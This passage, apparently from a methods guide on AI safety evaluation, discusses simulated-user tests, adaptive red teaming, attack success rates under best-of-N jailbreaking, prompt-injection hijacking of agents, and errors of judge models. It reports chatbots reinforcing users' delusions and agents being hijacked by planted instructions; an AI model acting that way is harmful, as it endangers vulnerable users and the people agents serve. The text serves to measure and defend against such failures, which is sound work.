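*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used a design like this, with 30 personas that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote based on 40 real cases in which a chatbot reinforced someone's delusions. Another model played these users in 16-turn conversations that moved on a set schedule from casual talk to distress, then to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The simulated user received new instructions at each stage, which helps stop the distress from fading. Each persona appeared in two versions with the same opening turns, one with distress alone and one that added a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient. Two raters with clinical training checked a sample of the user's messages. Their ratings agreed well with the intended level of distress and moderately with the intended presence of a delusion.

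When users were distressed but not delusional, each of the six target models supported a delusional belief in fewer than 6% of replies. When the user was delusional, the rate stayed below 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but rose to 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and to between 53% and 61% for three smaller models. The delusion also made models up to 4.5 times less likely to direct users to help, even though they recognised the distress about as often. A test with only distressed, non-delusional users would have made all six models look similarly unlikely to support delusions.

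The experiment varied distress and delusion, but one model played every user, so it can't show how much the results depend on that model, which could be a lot. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the user partly because it rarely broke character with a refusal or a helpline number. A simulated user that kept recommending helplines would be giving the response that the test is meant to look for in the target model.

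Seshadri and colleagues found their dialect and age gaps in shopping tasks, and the gaps may be larger or smaller when someone asks for help in a crisis. Safety evaluators could test this by giving simulated users the same problem and changing only their dialect, age or expertise.

### Why the number of personas matters

An evaluator usually wants to know how a target will treat users beyond the few simulated in the test. The personas are then a sample of users, and enlarging that sample requires adding personas. As with rerunning old scenarios, running more conversations with the same personas makes the result more precise only for those personas.

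*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (2026) covers 64,698 conversations but only eight personas. Agents achieved the user's goal 15.8 percentage points more often with the best persona than with the worst. If the conversations were independent, the standard error of the overall rate would be at most 0.2 points. But a range of 15.8 points among eight personas suggests a standard deviation of about 5.5 points between them. If the eight personas are treated as a random sample of users, the standard error is 5.5/√8, or about 2 points, which is ten times as large. Halving that error would take about 30 personas.

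This estimate is rough, partly because some personas may have had harder tasks. It also applies only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the eight personas. For a claim about those eight alone, the sample size is the number of conversations.

Aquilina and colleagues treated their 30 personas as a sample in their statistical analysis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a crisis test with six personas, each at two stages of suicidal thinking, which makes 12 conditions per chatbot but only six personas. Such a test can expose a dangerous reply, but it gives a poor estimate of how often vulnerable users in general would receive one.

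The personas also have to come from a defined population. In *AgentHabit* (2026), the simulated users' writing styles and feedback habits follow distributions measured in real chat logs, and each task uses the same persona for every model. *PersonaEval* (2026) uses 50 personas per application, selected from an existing collection by matching their profiles to a description of the application. Aquilina and colleagues' personas came from reported cases of harm, so they suit a study of how models fail but don't represent chatbot users in general. If one model writes all the personas, they will share its way of portraying a distressed person.

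## Red teaming that adapts to the model under test

In adaptive red teaming, a person or a model attacks the target, reads its replies and uses them to choose the next attack. Petri's auditor does this on a small scale when it rewinds a conversation. In red teaming, the whole test is a search for failures, usually scored by attack success rate. It is harder to say which users this rate covers than it is for a score based on personas drawn from a defined population.

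Each attack depends on the replies before it, so nobody can list the items in advance. The search often drops a harmful request as soon as one attack on it succeeds. Allowing the search more attempts raises the score, whereas running more rollouts on an ordinary test makes the score more precise.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model, which in their account has three parts:

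- a criterion for which replies count as a success for the attacker
- a distribution of goals, meaning the harmful requests an attacker might make
- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed

The quantity being estimated is the probability that the attacker reaches a goal drawn at random from that distribution, under those conditions. "Attack success rate" is a slightly misleading name for it, because the term usually means the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that work.

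Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable if the quantities they are meant to estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. As a medical analogy, they compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate on the new drug would not be a reason to prefer it, and enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison.

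A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for one attack method and 0.31 for another on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The first method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, and the second had one. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 replies will succeed 98% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the two rates which method is better.

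The second condition can fail even when the number of tries is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten requests that another study had labelled as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying with one would have been a clear violation. Seven were borderline and two were not violations at all. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate without doing much that its developer forbids. (The judge's mistakes can also distort the rate, by different amounts for different targets.)

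### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

If every request has a 2% chance of succeeding per attempt, 50 attempts at each will succeed at least once on 64% of the requests. If instead a tenth of the requests have a 20% chance and the rest have none, the average for a single attempt is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each will succeed only on nearly all of the vulnerable requests, or about 10% of the total.

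When requests have different single-attempt success rates *pᵢ*, the expected success rate after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ᵏ* over all requests. For a given single-attempt average, it is highest when every request has the same rate. With an average of 2%, 50 attempts would succeed on about 64% of requests if every request had a 2% rate, but on only 2% if two requests in 100 always succeeded and the rest never did. A report therefore has to give both the number of attempts and the distribution of success rates across requests.

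Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the distribution of success rates across requests matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 49 replies per request for each combination. With the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

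They also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 attack methods on this model with about 50 tries each. The best reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges and the requests come from the collection that included the doubtful political ones. Still, anyone who reports an attack's best result from 50 tries should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

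The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent by planting instructions in the data it reads. In its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the average success rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would have raised the average to 82%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance.

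VentureBeat reports a slower rise in attack success in Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single prompt injection rate would misrepresent both settings.

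### Predicting the rate for a larger budget

Evaluators can rarely afford thousands of attempts at every request, although an attacker might make them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result from a smaller test. They assume that success probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is then approximately

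1 − *C*/*N*^*α*,

where *C* depends on *α* and *β*. When many requests have probabilities close to zero, *α* is small and the rate rises slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests. They used 100 attempts at each request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the *k*-attempt formula gave an average error of 12.0 points. This simpler method predicts that any request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts will never succeed.

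The same experiments show that the attempt budget can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other.

A Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that attacks elicited one group of harmful behaviours almost every time, a long tail of others rarely, and many never in 100 attempts. Its model therefore includes a separate group with a success probability of exactly zero. The ordinary Beta model predicts that the rate will eventually approach 100%, while the version with a zero group levels off below that. However, 100 failed attempts aren't enough to tell whether a request is impossible or works once in 10,000 tries.

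### When the search stops at the first success

Stopping early saves money and doesn't change the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds within the budget, but it makes that share less informative if the evaluator publishes nothing else. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard rate counts an attack that worked on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget, and proposes a score that discounts later successes. The size of the discount is a choice, though, so a table of how many attempts each success took would be more informative.

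Stopping also separates two rates that people can easily confuse. Here are the expected results for the two hypothetical sets of requests, with up to 50 attempts at each request and a stop at the first success:

| Measure | Every request has a 2% chance | A tenth have 20%, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance on one attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Requests with at least one success | 64% | 10% |
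| Successes divided by all attempts | 2% | 0.2% |

In the second set, a vulnerable request takes about five attempts, while each of the others uses all 50. About 99% of the attempts therefore go to requests that can't succeed, which lowers the last figure to a tenth of the average chance.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are rates per attempt, so the 0.5% is not the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds. The rates also depend partly on where participants spent their effort, because they could switch between models and scenarios whenever they liked. But the gap between the two models is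 probably real in part, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

A search that stops at its first success can also stop at an attack that worked by luck. Suppose it tries up to 1,000 different attacks, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of working. It has a 63% chance of finding one that works, but that attack will almost certainly fail on the next try. The evaluator needs to rerun the attack several times and score the new replies to learn how often it works.

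Repeating only the grading tests how consistent the judge is. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, had a judge model score the results of successful searches again, and counted a success only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but did not fall when the judge's temperature was 0, so the drop came from the judge. Requiring ten verdicts in a row is also strict, since a reply that the judge calls harmful 95% of the time would pass only about 60% of the time.

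### Repeating the whole search

Rerunning the final attacks measures how reliably they work, but not how much luck went into finding them. In a second search, an early reply from the model might differ and lead the attacker to a stronger attack or to none. To measure how much the success rate would vary, an evaluator has to repeat the whole search with the same requests and budget.

*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) computes confidence intervals that include chance variation from both the searches and the test items. Its analysis draws one random sample of the completed searches and another of the test items, allowing repeats in both, and recalculates the result. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. The method needs several completed searches because a single one can't show how much results vary between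 searches.

Some published error bars leave out the variation that comes from training the attack generator. *SALSA* (2026) reports a success rate of 98.6% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five random seeds, but all five runs used the same trained generator. The rate was also so close to 100% that it had little room to vary.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three separate runs. Over each full run, the attacker's success rate was 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%, respectively. Each run had nearly 37,000 attacks, so chance in individual attacks would explain a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. The rest of the variation came from how the training unfolded, including differences in the defender. By the end of each run, attacks succeeded far more often than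 at the start, but their variety had fallen by almost 40%. A rising success rate can therefore come from an attacker repeatedly exploiting one weakness.

In *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026), an automated search for weaknesses in a GPT-4o-mini agent produced from 0 to 16 alerts, depending on the random seed. One version of the search averaged 4.6 alerts over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 6.0. If alerts had occurred independently at a steady rate, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1. Most alerts were false alarms, so they are a poor measure of security, but comparing versions on only one seed could have led to choosing the wrong one.

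Other reruns varied less, or no more than their small size would suggest. *AMT-X* (2026) ran the same 42 attacks three times, and 28, 29 and 33 fully succeeded. The standard deviation of the success rate was 6.3 percentage points, compared with the 7.0 expected by chance for 42 independent attacks with the same average success rate. However, the paper takes its detailed breakdowns from the run with 33 successes, the highest of the three. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0 to 11.5 points. The published averages are consistent with runs of only six or ten tasks, where one changed result moves the rate by 10 points or more.

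*Divide and Inject* (2026) repeated two adaptive searches three times each on four models, using the same 81 tasks. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 5.8 points, and the method that had looked stronger kept the higher average on all four models. Monteuuis and colleagues found that attacks mostly kept their ranking across five seeds, although success rates differed by up to 20 points, and by 50 points in one case with only ten prompts. They conclude that researchers who only want to rank attacks needn't report the seed. That is reasonable when the gaps between attacks are wide, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know whether the success rate is within a 10% limit.

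### Why two targets never face the same attacks

Suppose an evaluator runs the same attacker against models A and B, with the same 100 requests and budget. As with Bloom's simulated users, the attacker's second message depends on the target's first reply, so the two models soon face different attacks. The evaluator can compare how many requests each model resisted, but can't compare the models attack by attack. The result also depends on how well the attacker's usual tactics suit each model.

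Replaying the attacks that worked on A against B gives both models the same items, but the test is unfair because the search selected those attacks for beating A. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Attacks developed on a weak model could therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Attacks developed on a third model aren't selected for beating either A or B, although that model may resemble one of them more than the other.

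### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

Adaptive testing can find failures that fixed tests miss. When CAISI tested the security of an agent based on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

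*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same problem in 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The gap remains in newer models. In *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), attacks that did not adapt almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of a set of 7,826 harmful requests.

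A single failure can be important even if nobody knows the failure rate. If an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger, and does it again when the evaluator repeats the attack, the developer has a weakness to fix. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their conditions for comparing rates. The evaluator should still repeat the attack and have a person read the transcript, because a single alert might be a grading error or a fluke.

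Red teamers looking for failures can change tactics halfway, drop dull requests and spend a week on a promising one. This flexibility helps them find failures, but it makes it unclear what their success rate measures. To measure a rate, the evaluator has to fix the requests, the attacker, the budget and the stopping rule before starting.

CAISI combined the two by developing its attacks on a random subset of tasks and then testing them on tasks it had held back. The 81% comes from the held-back tasks, so it measures how well those attacks work on new tasks, not just on the ones where the search happened to succeed. This is narrower than measuring how well any attacker could do.

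After blocking an attack, a developer can replay it to check whether it still works, but needs a new search to find out whether other attacks work.

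## Errors added by the model that grades

In most of these tests, a judge model labels each transcript as a failure or not, and it can make two kinds of error. Random error is the variation in its scores when it grades the same transcript repeatedly. Systematic error is a mistake it makes every time, such as marking a refusal as harmful because the refusal mentions bombs.

Repetition reduces only the random part. If a judge's scores for a transcript average *b* points too high and have a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical (root-mean-square) error after averaging *k* scorings is

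√(*b*² + *σ*²/*k*).

With *b* = 1 and *σ* = 1.5, that is 1.8 points for one scoring and 1.2 for five. It never falls below 1.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* that asking a judge for a yes/no verdict several times and taking the majority can make the result less accurate. If the judge is right about a transcript 80% of the time, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

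### Consistent judges can be wrong

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. Most pairs were fairly stable, but the rate was over 20% for about a quarter of the 29. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so the rate may be lower for easier comparisons. The order of the answers also varied, so some of the disagreement may come from a preference for one position. A majority vote of eleven verdicts was usually enough to match the majority of all 50, but that larger majority could still be wrong.

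*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Qwen chose its favoured position about 69% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders. High test-retest reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

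Reliability statistics that can be calculated without knowing the right answers can miss a grading model's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of claims. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.52 for both Haiku's verdicts and perfect verdicts on the same answers. The coefficient mostly reflected how varied the answers were.

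Finding systematic errors in a judge, the model that grades, requires trusted labels, usually from people. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) propose first checking whether a judge's scores stay consistent when typos, line breaks or synonyms are added to its instructions. They compare the judge with human raters only if it passes this check.

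### What 40 transcripts can establish about Bloom's judge

Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom for both kinds of error. To measure random error, they had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models' scores barely varied, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score. GPT-5's scores varied widely, especially for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. Scoring each transcript several times would therefore help an evaluator who uses GPT-5 as the judge but add almost nothing with Claude Sonnet 4.

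Gupta and colleagues looked for systematic error by hand-scoring 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and comparing their scores with those of about a dozen judge models. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the transcripts in the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

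With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.72 to 0.93. This is good evidence that Opus orders transcripts much as these researchers do. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of about a dozen and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using Claude models' mistakes. They also chose transcripts from across the range of scores, so the correlation would probably be lower in a suite where nearly every transcript deserves a 1 or a 2.

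As with the GRE scores, two sets of scores can correlate highly even when one is consistently higher than the other. Bloom counts a transcript as a failure if it scores 7 or higher, so if Opus scored every transcript two points higher than a person would, every transcript that a person scored 5 or 6 would count as a failure. Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low, medium and high groups. Opus and the human raters agreed best on the low and high groups, and the few serious disagreements showed no pattern. But Bloom's threshold separates the medium group from the high one, so disagreements about medium transcripts can still change the elicitation rate.

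Forty transcripts are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. If 20 of them are harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 14% of harmless transcripts would still clear all 20 about 5% of the time. With 12 behaviours, there are only three or four transcripts for each, so a judge could be poor at recognising one behaviour without the test showing it.

### Eight evaluators, the same replies

Judges can differ enormously on the same material. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 replies. People marked about 45% of the replies as harmful. The published error rates imply that the judges would have reported these attack success rates:

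| Judge | Harmful replies it caught | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models, so the lowest rates may be weak evidence about stronger judges. But *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found large differences among eight evaluators that represent common practice in red-teaming research. Four were GPT-4o with different instructions, three were safety classifiers, and one only looked for refusal phrases.

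Eight evaluators scored the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models to harmful requests with an attack string attached. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One of the researchers also labelled every reply and found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The evaluators all agreed on 928 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had marked as successful attacks.

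The attack success rate also depended on the cutoff score. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Two evaluators ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite order for robustness to attacks. The HarmBench classifier measured attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, whereas OpenAI's moderation tool measured 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the difference measured by the moderation tool remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and reviews. The moderation tool flagged some of Llama 3's refusals, mostly those that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

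Raw agreement would have hidden how badly the moderation tool did. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of replies, but a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed on 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

The moderation tool's kappa was 0.21. The best evaluator, a GPT-4o judge with written criteria for harm, reached 0.81.

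Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and one person's labels can't settle whether an absurd fake news story is harmful. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. An evaluator has to choose a definition before measuring the judge's error, because the definition is part of what is being measured. The choice matters less when differences are large. A second attack, which disables a model's tendency to refuse, worked far better than the first according to all eight evaluators.

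### Judging replies to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the output of five attack methods against four open models. People labelled 6,642 replies that a first judge had marked as harmful, and found only 22% of them harmful. Four other safety judges averaged less than 60% accuracy on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would get 50% right.

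Safety judges may be more accurate across all replies than they were in this test. The test left out everything the first judge had cleared, including most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. But the replies it kept are the ones counted as successes in an attack success rate, so errors on them matter a great deal.

A search with many attempts gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, then 500 attempts at a request will produce at least one false success 39% of the time. In one comparison, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest success rate at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed. This adjustment can't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, because nobody labelled the replies it hadn't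 flagged. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request rather than stopping at the first.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. For some kinds of request, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of them misjudged a reply, the fourth was usually wrong too. Averaging three judges' scores, as Slater and colleagues did in their Petri study, can't remove an error that all three share.

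### Why new items put an old check in doubt

A judge's error rates depend on the transcripts it grades, so they can change even when the judge stays the same. A newly generated test suite contains situations where nobody has checked the judge's accuracy, and a new target model may write differently even in familiar situations.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured grading errors across 35 versions of a coding agent, each with a different model or settings. Three judge models read each version's solutions to the same 250 software problems and predicted whether they worked. The projects' own tests determined the correct answers. One judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted between 9.5% and 90% of the failed solutions, depending on the version. All three judges accepted failures from more capable versions more often than failures from weaker ones on the same problems. Repeating the scoring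 would not have revealed this pattern, because the judges gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time when they reread a solution.

The reference answers also have errors. Another model, which could see the official fix, disputed 23% of the failed solutions that most judges had accepted. But its objections were no more common for more capable versions, so they don't explain the trend.

In a customer-service test, a judge's error reversed the ranking of two models. A check of the final database showed that GPT-4o's success rate on shopping tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, as judge, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. Claude regularly broke a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, and GPT-6 Sol often cited this rule when it rejected Claude's work. The database check didn't cover the rule, so it and the judge were partly measuring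 different things.

The length of a transcript may also affect how accurately a model grades it. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of transcripts, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the whole cause, because longer tasks may differ in other ways.

These experiments measured whether agents completed tasks, and harm may be easier or harder to recognise than task completion. But a safety judge could similarly miss one harmful action among dozens of ordinary ones, or accept a capable model's plausible excuse. Bloom's 0.86 is therefore only weak evidence about how Opus would grade a new target in 50-step tasks.

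### Correcting a low rate

A yes/no judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean rollouts it clears. Suppose a target's true failure rate is 1%, and the judge has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Of 10,000 rollouts, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 clean rollouts, which is 198. The reported failure rate is 293 out of 10,000, or 2.9%, and about two-thirds of the flagged rollouts are false alarms.

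If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a formula from medical testing recovers the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0093/0.93, or 1%.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. Keeping the observed rate at 2.93% and the sensitivity at 95% gives:

| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate |
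|---|---|
| 97.0% | −0.1% |
| 97.5% | 0.5% |
| 98.0% | 1.0% |
| 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 99.0% | 2.1% |

Evaluators have to estimate the specificity from transcripts that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Let *q* be the observed rate from *n* rollouts and *r* the corrected rate. If people have labelled *m*₀ clean transcripts and *m*₁ failures to estimate the specificity *Sp* and sensitivity *Se*, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

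[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *r*²*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁]/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

When *r* is 1%, the sensitivity term almost disappears, because *r*² is 0.0001. The specificity term keeps nearly its full weight, because almost every rollout is clean and could be wrongly flagged.

With 1,000 rollouts, 500 labelled clean transcripts and 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 2.7%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the upper limit would be about 2.1%. Even an unlimited number of rollouts would leave a margin of ±1.3 points, and reducing that to ±0.5 would take about 3,400 labelled clean transcripts. At low failure rates, most of the labelling should therefore go to clean transcripts. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to decide how to divide the rest.

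The interval doesn't allow for error rates that change between targets. Suppose the grader's specificity is 96% on a new target's transcripts, but the evaluator still corrects with 98%. If the target's true rate is 1%, the observed rate is 4.9% and the corrected rate is 3.1%. More rollouts would narrow the interval around 3.1% instead of the true 1%.

The formula also divides any such mismatch by sensitivity + specificity − 1. A divisor of 0.93 barely enlarges the mismatch, but poor judges have much smaller divisors. In Li's coding tests, the judges' median divisors were between 0.19 and 0.38. Correcting a new version's score with the previous version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's divisor was 0.09 for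 one model and 0.38 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model separately before using one correction for both.

### Having people read a random sample

Alternatively, people can label a random sample of rollouts from the test itself. These labels come from the same target model and items as the score, so nobody has to assume that the judge's old error rates still apply.

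Such audits have found large one-sided errors. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, a person checked 855 pairs of responses. The judge had attributed unsafe behaviour to memory in 161 pairs. The person agreed in 81 of them and found no cases the judge had missed, so the judge's rate was about double the human one. *SARSteer* (2025) reports 43 false alarms and three misses in a check of 500 replies. It concludes that its published attack success rates are upper bounds, which holds only if false alarms also outnumber misses in the unchecked replies.

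When failures are rare, a simple random sample contains few of them. An evaluator can get a better estimate by reading a larger share of the flagged rollouts and weighting the results. Suppose the judge flags 29 of 1,000 rollouts. People read all 29 and confirm nine failures, then read a random 300 of the other 971 and find one more. That one represents about three failures (971/300) among the unflagged rollouts, so the estimated overall rate is about 1.2%. Reading only the flagged rollouts would have given 0.9% and no information about failures the judge missed. Even if the 300 had contained no failures, the rate among the unflagged rollouts could still be about 1%.

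Ameur and colleagues recommend random audits as the default when there is money for human labels. In their simulation of four agents, correcting every agent's score with the same error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, while audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. Evaluators should fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks. When the researchers recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every rollout, it contained the true rate at every check in only 54% of simulated runs.

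The judge's scores can make an audit more precise, but a weak judge adds little precision. When Li simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide using the reference answers alone, and 14.2 points wide when the judge's scores were added.

Human labels contain errors too. In the web-agent data, two experts agreed on 89% of the transcripts they both labelled. Wan and colleagues' annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. If the true failure rate is 1%, a person who wrongly marks 2% of clean transcripts as failures inflates the estimate as much as a model judge with the same error rate would. At least two people should therefore read every transcript that could count as a failure, using a definition of failure written before they start.

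## Separating the sources of variance and comparing models

The team whose target scored 6% has several sources of error to combine. Another generator might have written harder scenarios, another 100 scenarios from the same generator might have revealed more failures, and the target or the judge might have responded differently on a second run. The interval from 2.8% to 12.5% did not account for the choice of generator.

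Generalizability theory is a statistical method for measuring such errors separately and then adding them up. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational tests, where an essay's mark depends on the topic and the examiner as well as the student. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) explains that the method divides the variance in scores among raters, tasks and occasions, then predicts how reliable other test designs would be.

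### Planning the study

An evaluator first chooses what to measure. A developer who wants to keep a model's failure rate under 10% needs an estimate of that rate, while one choosing between two models needs the difference between their rates. Anything that raises both rates equally does not affect that difference.

The next step is to list everything that could reasonably have been different, such as the generator, the scenarios, the rollouts and the judge. To decide which of these count as error, Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, suggest looking at how the result will be worded. If the result names a setting, that setting is part of the question, and each of its values gets its own result. If the result doesn't name the setting and one value could stand in for another, the evaluator should average over it. By this rule, "the target fails 6% of scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.1"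 has no generator error, but "the target fails 6% of the time" does. They recommend reporting the settings separately when in doubt.

The evaluator then chooses which factors to cross and which to nest. Two factors are crossed if every combination occurs, as when three judges all score the same 100 transcripts. Crossing shows whether a judge is strict in general or only about certain scenarios. Scenarios are nested in generators because each generator writes its own. The model that plays the user can be crossed with scenarios, as in Gupta and colleagues' study, where four models each played the user in the same 50 scenarios.

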